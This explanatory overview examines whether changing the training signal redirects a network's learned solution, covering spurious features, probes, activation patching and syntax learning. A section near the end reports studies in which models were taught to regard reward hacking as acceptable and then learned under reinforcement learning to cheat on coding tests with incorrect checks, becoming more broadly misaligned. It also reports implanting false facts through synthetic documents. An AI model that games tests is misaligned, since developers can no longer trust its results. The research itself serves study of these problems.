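# Whether a Model's Learned Solution Can Be Redirected by Changing the Learning Signal

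## What is a learned solution, and what counts as redirecting it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the outputs the developer wants, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. The network ends up with one particular way of computing outputs from inputs, which the developer has chosen only indirectly. This internal computation is the network's learned solution. Two networks can give the same outputs on every training example but have different learned solutions, so they may give different outputs on new inputs.

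Developers can influence what solution a model learns through the learning signal, which is everything that determines the weight updates: the data and labels, the loss or reward, any penalties, and any masking of the updates. Redirecting a learned solution means changing the learning signal so that training produces a different internal computation.

### From a loss to a weight update

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training labels. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

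new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where η, the learning rate, sets the step size. The algorithm repeats this many times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the aim as the network whose predictions deviate least, on average, from the true labels. The plain version of that aim has no term for how the network arrives at a label.

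### Core and spurious features

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes Waterbirds, a standard dataset for training models to sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Most of the landbirds appear on land and most of the waterbirds over water. A duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, so the bird is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the correct answer. The background is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the correct answer in training but does not determine it.

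Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut feature ("spurious" is a near-synonym in this literature). In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three definitions in use: a feature that works on data like the training data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. They define a core feature more strictly and simply, as one that takes the same value for any two inputs exactly when their labels are the same.

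Under that definition, if every waterbird in the training set were over water and every landbird on land, the background would also pass the test on those photographs. The background is spurious only because it would fail the test on photographs outside the set.

### The same features, weighted differently

We can state this exactly for a very small classifier. Let c be the core feature (the bird) and s the spurious one (the background). Each is either +1 or −1, and both equal the label in every training example. The classifier computes a score, which is a weighted sum of c and s, and outputs the score's sign.

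| Case | c | s | Correct label | 0.4c + 0.6s | 0.6c + 0.4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.0, right | +1.0, right |
| Training | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.0, right | −1.0, right |
| Background reversed | +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.2, wrong | +0.2, right |
| Background reversed | −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.2, wrong | −0.2, right |

The classifier makes no training errors with either set of weights. It gets every reversed case wrong with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but every one right with 0.6 and 0.4, although both versions have the same two features.

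So it matters whether one asks what a network represents or what it relies on. A network represents a feature if the feature can be read off its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the feature from the activations. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. The classifier with weights 0.4 and 0.6 represents the bird, because c is one of its two numbers. But flipping c alone in a training example lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.2, which leaves the output label unchanged, so the classifier relies on the background rather than the bird.

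*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) also distinguishes the features a model represents from those it uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in larger networks a feature can be decodable without being used, or used without being decodable, so a probe alone cannot establish whether a model relies on a feature.

Whether a classifier relies on a feature can depend on whether "output" means the label or the score. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the stricter definition, under which a classifier ignores a feature only if no change to that feature changes the score. By that definition even the good classifier relies on the background, since reversing s lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.2. The distinction matters because this reliance can produce a wrong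 label. If a new photograph had an unusually strong background, with s at −2 and c at +1, the score would be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the label would be wrong.

### Why the data leave the choice open

Let y be the label, and let the loss on each example be exp(−y × score), an exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues also use. When c and s both equal y, the loss is exp(−(w_c + w_s)), where w_c and w_s are the two weights, so it depends only on their sum. Fitting the data therefore amounts to solving one equation in two unknowns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the same comparison to explain underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when the procedure could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. *Predicting is not Understanding*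 (2022) instead defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that yield different predictions outside the training distribution.

In this example, the starting weights alone break the tie. Because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, its slope is the same for both, and each step of gradient descent raises both by the same amount. A run that starts at w_c = 0 and w_s = 0.2 passes through 0.4 and 0.6, while a run that starts at 0.2 and 0 passes through 0.6 and 0.4. The two runs have the same loss at every step, and the gap of 0.2 between the weights never closes. In real training, a random seed typically sets the starting weights, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that such arbitrary choices can determine how a deployed model behaves.

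A model's preference between equally predictive features need not be due to chance. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. Suppose the background fills so much of the picture that s enters the sum at double strength, as 2s. Its weight then grows twice as fast as w_c and multiplies an input twice as large, so if both weights start at zero, the background contributes four times as much to the score as the bird does, even though the two features are equally predictive.

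A harder case arises when the spurious feature improves accuracy in training. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions. The marks reflect some of the doctor's judgement, possibly including information that is not in the image, so a classifier that ignored them would score worse on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where a model can learn a better solution without losing training accuracy. To redirect a model in a structural conflict, the changed signal has to favour a solution that is less accurate on the training data.

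### What a developer can change

The little classifier gives a feel for the options. Take the unlucky start, w_c = 0 and w_s = 0.2.

- Examples. Let the background disagree with the label in one photograph out of ten. The gap between the weights now moves steadily in favour of c, and the reversed cases eventually come out right. The background weight does not go away, though. Working the equations through, it settles near 1.1 while w_c keeps growing, slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the general version for linear classifiers: the spurious share of the score can shrink as slowly as one over the logarithm of training time.
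- Labels. These help only on examples where the features differ. If c and s are equal throughout, no relabelling can separate them.
- The loss. A developer can count some examples more heavily, or minimise the loss on the worst-served group of examples in place of the average. Again this needs at least a few examples where c and s disagree.
- Penalties. An added term such as λ × w_s², with λ setting its strength, pushes the background weight down and leaves the other alone. It works even when c and s never disagree, but the developer has to know where in the network the background is.
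- Gradient masks. A mask sets chosen parts of the update to zero. Block the update to w_s and it stays at 0.2, while w_c climbs past it. This, too, needs to be aimed.
- Training context. The developer adds something to the input, such as an instruction, during training and takes it away afterwards.

The starting weights and the architecture also shape the outcome, but they are not on the list because they are not part of the learning signal.

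### How language models get their training

The learning signal for a large language model comes in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the network in several ways, which means training it further, usually on a smaller dataset. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts current practice into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

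Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given responses, token by token. It is largely what turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, if the answers can be verified, or from a reward model, which is a network that developers train on human comparisons between pairs of responses.

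The KL penalty limits this. It reduces the reward by β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. The reference is typically the model after SFT, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For each pair of responses, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with larger updates when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

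Both of the last two methods aim at the same optimum, and it has a simple form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then with β = 0.5 the one with the higher reward ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other. The formula specifies the output probabilities but not the internal computation that produces them, as was true of the loss in the bird example. The reward also combines several properties into one number. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a sum of scores for separate concepts, some of which correlate with the preference labels even though no one meant to reward them. If annotators' preferred answers are both more accurate and more flattering, accuracy corresponds to c and flattery to s.

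Bhalla and colleagues also describe how a developer can intervene on the data, the prompt, the model's internal activations during training, or the reward. The prompt is the least obvious of these. If the training prompt already includes an instruction to flatter, the model can associate flattery with that temporary instruction, which makes the update less likely to turn it into a general habit.

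### Four things that can happen

Changing the signal and training again may leave the solution unchanged. If a developer adds photographs in which bird and background still agree, the loss falls and the scores rise, but the model still gets every reversed case wrong. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives this a general form for small changes in the data mixture. It treats the resulting change in the network's internal measurements as a linear function of the change in the data, so no reweighting can reach a target outside the directions this function can produce. In the bird example, the available examples only push the two weights up together, so reweighting the examples cannot raise one weight and lower the other.

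The network can also keep its features and weight them differently, as in the change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4. Izmailov and colleagues make this distinction precise for image classifiers. They split the network into a feature extractor and a final layer that combines the features, then check which part a better training method has improved.

A new mechanism is a larger change. Wang and Murfet's example is a network that classifies strings of brackets as well formed or not. Two rules agree on its training data: accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept it only if the brackets nest properly. The strings "(())" and "))((" have identical counts. A network that only counts brackets cannot tell them apart however it weights its counts, so it needs a new computation to reject only the second. In deep networks, the distinction between a new mechanism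 and reweighting is blurry, because new weights in an early layer create new features for later layers.

The fourth possibility is that the old mechanism remains beneath the new behavior or still operates in some contexts. Suppose the retrained classifier computes (0.4 + 0.4k)c + 0.6s, where k is 1 on inputs that resemble the new training data and 0 elsewhere. When k is 1, the bird outweighs the background, 0.8 to 0.6, and the classifier gets the reversed cases right. When k is 0, the weights are the original 0.4 and 0.6, and it gets every reversed case wrong. A test that uses only inputs like the new training data can't distinguish this classifier from one whose weights have changed for all inputs, because their labels match.

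## How can one tell whether the internal solution has changed?

A model can score well while still retaining an old solution, as in the classifier with the switch k. Researchers therefore also alter the input, read or overwrite the activations, compare the weights, or train the network further, though each of these tests can mislead.

### Altering the inputs

The simplest test is to change one property of the input and see whether the output changes. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) base their definition of mechanistic similarity on this test in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They treat each image as generated from independent attributes, such as shape and background, and alter one attribute at a time. A model is invariant to an alteration if the alteration does not raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same alterations.

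If the loss counts classification errors, one of the two bird classifiers is invariant to reversing the background and the other is invariant to reversing the bird, so the definition counts them as mechanistically dissimilar. But under the exponential loss, any reversal raises the loss of both classifiers. Neither is invariant to any reversal, so the definition counts them as similar.

To run the test on real networks, Lubana and colleagues needed images whose attributes they could alter separately. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made the box's position depend on the class. In one experiment, 60% of the training images had the box. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without it, hoping the network would stop relying on the box. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for ordinary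 fine-tuning and for their method, which adds two penalties to the loss.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position that matches the class | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Matching box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4 | 8.75 |

A developer who tested only on images without the box would slightly prefer ordinary fine-tuning. The other rows show that the network still classified almost every image with a box by the box, even when the photograph underneath showed something else.

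If two models respond differently to the same altered input, they must compute different functions. But the difference may come from new weights on old features rather than from a new mechanism. If the models respond alike, the result covers only the attributes tested, in the contexts where they were tested.

Even unlimited testing on altered inputs may not reveal which solution a network has learned. One network might check whether brackets are balanced by keeping a running count of how many are open, and another by repeatedly deleting adjacent matching pairs. They would give the same answer for every string, so telling them apart requires examining their internal computations.

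### Reading features with a probe

Before and after changing the learning signal, a researcher can train one probe to identify the bird from the activations and another to identify the background. High accuracy shows that the network represents the feature, but later layers may not use it.

In language models too, a probe can read information that has no measurable effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a result by Konrad and colleagues on moral judgements. A linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from the model's activations, but the direction for the framing was almost at right angles to the direction that set the verdict, and it had no measurable effect on the verdict.

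Probes can miss a change in which features a model relies on. Retraining only the last layer leaves all earlier activations unchanged, so a probe on those activations gives the same result no matter how much the model's reliance on each feature has shifted.

A flexible probe may also score well by memorising which activations go with which labels, even if the labels are unrelated to anything the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for instance by giving each word a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe that scores well on the random tags must have learned them itself. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the arbitrary ones. A probe that gets 97% on the real labels and 92% on the arbitrary ones has a selectivity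 of only 5 points, so the 97% is weak evidence that the network encodes the real labels. A simpler probe that gets 94% and 60% gives much better evidence.

Even a highly selective probe can read a feature that the network does not use. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an intervention. It removes the readable information from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

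### Patching activations

The most common intervention is activation patching. It needs a pair of inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as a positive and a negative film review.

1. Run the model on the unfavourable review (the source) and store its activations at one site, meaning one layer and one position in the text.
2. Run the model on the favourable review (the base), but overwrite the activations at that site with the stored ones.
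3. Measure how far the answer moves from the base's answer towards the source's.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the answer by its log odds, the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. They write T for the change in log odds from replacing the whole input. If the patch changes the log odds by half of T, the patched site carries about half of the difference between the reviews.

Patching the whole state at a site copies everything that differs between the two runs, so it cannot single out one concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to do that by learning which part of the state to copy. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let d be a direction of length 1. DAS replaces the base state with

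base state + d × (d · Δ)

so only the part of the difference that lies along d crosses over. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts d until the patched model gives the source's answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the source's answer becomes more probable. DAS can also learn several directions at once, which together form a subspace. Researchers have generally taken a large effect on new pairs as evidence that the learned direction carries the concept.

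### How the objective inflates the effect

CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts in language models, includes whole-state patching as a baseline. The median ratio of the DAS score to that baseline is between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. This is puzzling because the whole state contains the part that DAS copies.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this geometrically. Let w be the gradient of the log odds at the site, which measures how fast the log odds change as each number in the state increases. To a first approximation, patching the whole state changes the log odds by w · Δ, and patching along d changes them by (w · d)(d · Δ).

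In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so changing the input affects only the first number in the state, but the answer depends on both. Patching the whole state moves the answer by 1. If d lies halfway between Δ and w, at about (0.92, 0.38), patching along d moves the state by about (0.85, 0.35) and the answer by about 1.21. The answer moves further because this patch also changes the second number, which the source input never changed. In the whole-state patch, the component perpendicular to d cancels that 0.35 and contributes −0.21 to the answer.

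If w is (0, 1) instead, the answer depends only on the second number, but the input changes only the first. Patching the whole state therefore leaves the answer unchanged, while patching along the halfway direction still moves it by 0.5.

So an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect pushes d towards directions whose effect exceeds what the network produces by itself. When all pairs share one direction w, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect, where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. Across the two-answer tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows an effect about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

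They tested the explanation on 90 tasks in fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Patching the whole state just before the output moves the answer by exactly T, so any larger effect is excess. Distributed alignment search (DAS) with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, with a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 T depending on the model. They then changed only the loss, to a squared error with T as its target. Starting from the same directions, training now produced effects a median of 3.0% away from T. The data and the network were the same, so the excess must come from the objective. Testing on held-out pairs, the usual safeguard, mostly did not remove the excess.

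Inside the network, the effect of DAS is compared with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. In the six smallest models, DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded the effect of whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input reached. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the answer even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the text. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T.

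One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's larger discrepancies comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B processing a film review. At the verb "cherished", in layer 10, patching the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. Most of the excess came through the attention weights, which set how much each position in the text draws on the others. The DAS direction made the last word draw more heavily on the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their unpatched values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 T.

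This matters whenever we compare a network before and after retraining. Suppose retraining changes w from (1, 1) to (0, 1) in the example above. The network no longer passes on any of the change in the input, so the whole-state effect drops from 1 to 0. But the effect of a freshly trained direction drops only from 1.21 to 0.5, so someone using DAS alone would conclude that about two fifths of the reliance remained.

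Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect at the same site next to every learned effect, and checking how much remains when attention is held fixed. Where the whole state has no effect, a learned effect is no evidence that the network uses the site. Counting correct answers instead of measuring log odds does not solve the problem, because once both patches get every pair right, the count can't show that the learned effect is larger than the whole-state effect.

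The reference can also miss an effect that depends on three or more regions of the text together. The experiments were limited to base models, rather than instruction-tuned ones, and to single directions inside the network.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when replacing part of a network's internal state has an effect that replacing the whole state does not. Makelov and colleagues described one form of this as an illusion in 2024, while Wu and colleagues replied that it may reveal latent structure in the network. The whole-state effect seems the better guide to what a network relies on now, but latent structure could still matter to someone who wants to know what further training or editing might bring out.

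### The straight line between two models

One can also compare the weights of two networks. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for all their weights, and move from one to the other in a straight line:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t going from 0 to 1

To test whether two networks are linearly connected, one measures the loss at each point θ(t) on the straight line between their weights. If the loss rises above a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends, there is a loss barrier; otherwise, the networks are linearly connected.

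Shuffling the hidden units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges a network's weights without changing what it computes. Averaging the weights of two networks that differ only in this way can still produce a network that performs badly. Lubana and colleagues therefore match units with similar activations before they interpolate between two networks. A poor match could leave a loss barrier between networks that compute the same function.

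They conjecture that if a barrier remains after this step, the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. They show this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments in other settings. When they fine-tuned networks that relied on the box, small and medium learning rates mostly produced no barrier, and the fine-tuned networks responded to altered images much as before. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box.

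In one exception, the box had matched the class in every training image, and even a small learning rate gave a barrier. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network had learned nothing from the photographs, so it had no old mechanism to use when the box disappeared.

The absence of a loss barrier between two models does not show that they use the same mechanism, and Lubana and colleagues do not claim that it does. In the bird classifier, the two weights add up to 1 everywhere on the line from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4), so the training loss is constant and there is no barrier. Yet one end relies more on the background and the other more on the bird. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the two mechanisms are about equally complex. Testing curved paths doesn't help either, because they easily found low-loss quadratic paths between dissimilar networks.

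Their own fine-tuning method turns the test into a training objective. One penalty raises the loss, up to a cap, along the straight line between the old and new weights. The other pulls together the average activations for images with and without the box. Because training produces this loss barrier directly, the barrier is no longer independent evidence. The evidence that the method worked is the accuracy on altered images.

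### Stress tests

A network may pass all these tests and still slip back easily. Stress tests put it in conditions that favour the old solution.

One test is to retrain the changed network on the old data, count the steps until the old behaviour returns, and compare that number with how many steps a similar network needs to learn the behaviour for the first time. Faster relearning suggests that part of the old mechanism was still there. Without the comparison, the result is hard to interpret, because any network quickly learns a highly available feature like the background.

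Another test is to remove the added loss term and continue training. Suppose the background enters the bird classifier at double strength, as 2s, and a heavy penalty has held its weight w_s at 0 while the bird's weight w_c has grown to 3. Without the penalty, each step raises w_s by twice as much as w_c. By the time w_c reaches 4, w_s has reached 2, and the background contributes as much to the score as the bird. With a little more training, the classifier gets the reversed cases wrong. No hidden mechanism remained when the penalty ended, because w_s was 0. The classifier relearned the background from data in which the background still predicted the label. A relapse can therefore show that the solution depends on the extra signal without showing that the old solution remained in the model.

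The third is to change the context. For the classifier with the switch, this means finding inputs where k is 0. If the old behaviour appears there, the network can still produce it. If it doesn't, the network might still produce it in contexts that weren't tried.

### How deeply do language models hold implanted facts?

Work on false facts combines most of these tests. In synthetic document finetuning, developers train a language model on machine-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assume a false claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far the model then treats the claim like real knowledge, which they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages in each run. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the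 claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they also tried putting the claims in the prompt and using a method that overwrites specific associations in the weights.

One of the implanted false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. For the internal test, they trained a probe on 200 unrelated true and false statements and applied it to the implanted ones.

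The overwriting method did poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both did well on the generality tests, and the probe mostly classified their false claims as true. When challenged, prompted models often dropped the claim, while models trained on documents usually defended it, a difference the probe alone would not have revealed.

The least plausible facts were brittle even after document training. The model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The form of the question plays much the same role here as k does in the classifier with the switch.

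Slocum and colleagues then gave the probe a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and searched for a single direction that separated true from false. They tested the probe on each fact after training it on the other 59. It identified most of the false facts as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection is weak evidence that the model disbelieved a fact, however, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

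Other experiments have had less success getting models to use an implanted fact. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early trials, models reliably stated the implanted belief when asked about it directly but often did not use it in downstream tasks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added further training as a different kind of stress. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. The model adopted this view when questioned directly, in related tasks and under adversarial pressure. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to cheat.

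Models that learn to cheat in this way can become misaligned more broadly. In the same setup, an instruction in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable prevented this. The documents made the misalignment worse, although they should have helped too if they had implanted the same idea deeply. On a misalignment score averaged over ten measures, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The p-value was 0.008, the smallest possible when comparing four runs with five.

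This is good evidence that passing the depth tests does not predict how later training will generalise, but weaker evidence about the belief itself. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment, which could happen even if the model also absorbed the favourable view. In a second experiment, documents that tied reward hacking to consequentialist ethics did steer later training as intended. They conclude that the method can add a new association more easily than override an old one, though they tested only one model and one training environment.

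Depth tests also lose value when developers train models to pass them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat text inside a special tag in its prompt as fact. They counted a response as showing belief if it acted on the fact without naming the tag as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag, which is almost exactly what the belief rate measures. The rate rose further on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also became harder to trust as a measure of belief.

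Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' internals, using a method that translates mid-layer activations into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. When the tag held a false fact, such words came up often in the original model and hardly at all in the trained models. But the trained models gave up the fact under pushback more often than models trained on documents about that one fact. The method could also miss a sign of falsity that training had moved elsewhere, because they fitted it to the original model.

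| Test | What it detects | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Reliance on a chosen attribute | Misses attributes and contexts that nobody varied |
| Probe | Information that is readable from the activations | Counts features that the network ignores; a flexible probe can learn the labels itself |
| Whole-state patching | Whether a difference between two inputs passes through a site | Cannot single out one concept; misses effects that need several sites together |
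| Distributed alignment search | A direction that can move the answer | The training objective inflates the effect, even where the whole state has none |
| Straight line between weights | A barrier suggests different mechanisms | Badly matched units create false barriers; the absence of a barrier proves little |
| Quick relearning | Remains of the old mechanism | Easy features come back fast in any network |
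| Removing the added loss term | Dependence on the extra signal | Mistakes fresh learning for a surviving mechanism |
| Changed context | Old behaviour outside the training context | Misses contexts that nobody tried |
| Depth tests for facts | Use of an implanted fact in related tasks and under challenge | Do not predict the effects of later training; lose value when developers train against them |

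## Does the training objective decide which rule a network learns from scratch?

One way to change the learning signal is to keep the training examples and change what the network must predict about them. In small transformers (the architecture behind today's large language models), the objective can affect which of two grammatical rules a network learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on synthetic sentences. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word from the words before it, consistently led to the correct rule. Later experiments show that even language modelling fails if the training sentences lack the right structure.

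### Two rules that fit the same sentences

The main task is to turn a statement into a question by moving one auxiliary verb ("do", "does", "don't" or "doesn't") to the front:

- "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?"
- "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?"

The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it is. Both rules give the right question here, but they disagree when a relative clause follows the subject, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

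The training set has 50,000 pairs of statements and questions. None has a relative clause on the subject, so both rules fit every pair. In another 50,000 examples, the network only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements have a relative clause on the subject. A marker after each statement indicates whether to copy it or form a question. The network therefore sees sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, but never the matching questions. If it learns the linear rule, it scores 100% on ordinary test sentences and 0% on sentences where the two rules produce different questions.

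Ahuja and colleagues used four more tasks with the same design. One is German question formation. In passivisation, the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front and the linear rule moves the second noun. In tense reinflection, the network puts a past-tense sentence into the present, and the verb agrees with its subject under the hierarchical rule or with the most recent noun under the linear rule. Simple agreement keeps only the present-tense sentence. After "my zebra by the yaks", for example, the network should prefer "swims" to "swim".

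### What each objective scores

The second walrus sentence has 11 tokens, counting the full stop and the marker, and its question has 10. The five objectives use these tokens differently.

| Objective | What the network sees | What the loss scores |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | The tokens so far | All 21 tokens |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The whole statement, through a separate encoder, and the question so far | The 10 tokens of the question |
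| Prefix language modelling | The tokens so far | The 10 tokens of the question |
| Classification | The statement | One choice among the four auxiliaries for the first word |
| Cloze completion | The statement, and the question with gaps where an auxiliary might stand | The gaps, each of which takes an auxiliary or "empty" |

Ahuja and colleagues trained every network from random weights, using five random seeds per condition. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test sentences. On sentences where the rules give different answers, language modelling averaged about 75% for English question formation and tense reinflection, and close to 100% for the other three tasks. Sequence-to-sequence training came close to language modelling on tense reinflection, and prefix language modelling did well on passivisation, but both did much worse on the other tasks. Changing the depth,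 width or number of attention heads did not bring any other objective up to language modelling's 76% on English question formation.

The sequence-to-sequence model may have done well on tense reinflection without learning the hierarchical rule. In that dataset the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network can score well by making the verb agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues used a probe to predict each word's grammatical category from the final layer. It was right 99% of the time for the language model and 50% for the sequence-to-sequence model.

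### Why scoring the input may help

The version of prefix language modelling in the table differs from ordinary language modelling only in leaving the input unscored. In the statement "My walrus that does like the dogs does move", the network has to connect the second "does" to the walrus to predict it rather than "do", although the plural "dogs" is nearer. When the network later reproduces the statement as output, it can copy the word. Scoring the input therefore rewards the network for tracking which verb belongs to which noun, and that information also identifies the main auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that one hierarchical description of whole sentences may be simpler than a separate linear rule for each dependency.

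If this is right, the copied statements should matter a great deal, because only they have relative clauses attached to the subject. When Ahuja and colleagues removed the copying examples, models trained on language modelling became much less accurate on English questions.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested the role of the copied statements more directly by using language modelling throughout and changing only which statements the network copied. When every copied statement had a relative clause interrupting its main clause (centre embedding), the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When the relative clauses came only at the end, or there was no copying, all 50 seeds failed to learn it, so language modelling is not enough by itself.

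Training the network to predict the input is not strictly necessary either. 12-layer networks trained with prefix language modelling averaged 60% on English questions, and three of the five seeds generalised perfectly. On German questions and passivisation, some configurations did as well as language modelling.

Averages like these can hide large differences between runs. Qin and colleagues found that when the copied statements mixed the two structures, the runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the separating sentences. Other runs kept oscillating, even though their training loss and their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which used 80 seeds per configuration, also describes a distribution with two peaks. Changing the objective or the data changes the odds of getting a given rule, but a particular run may still produce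 the other one.

### The earlier failures and the long delay

Researchers had previously attributed the linear behaviour to the transformer architecture. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained sequence-to-sequence transformers with early stopping. On sentences that separate the two rules, the median run produced the hierarchical rule's first word only 0.03% of the time. They concluded that transformers succeed on grammar tests because of huge training sets rather than any bias in the architecture.

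Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training networks long after accuracy on ordinary sentences had levelled off. Average accuracy on the separating sentences rose from under 40% to just under 90% for question formation, and from under 50% to just under 80% for tense reinflection. They called this delayed change structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for when a network begins to generalise long after fitting its training data. It happened most often in networks of intermediate depth, and they attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too early and to using networks that were too shallow or too deep.

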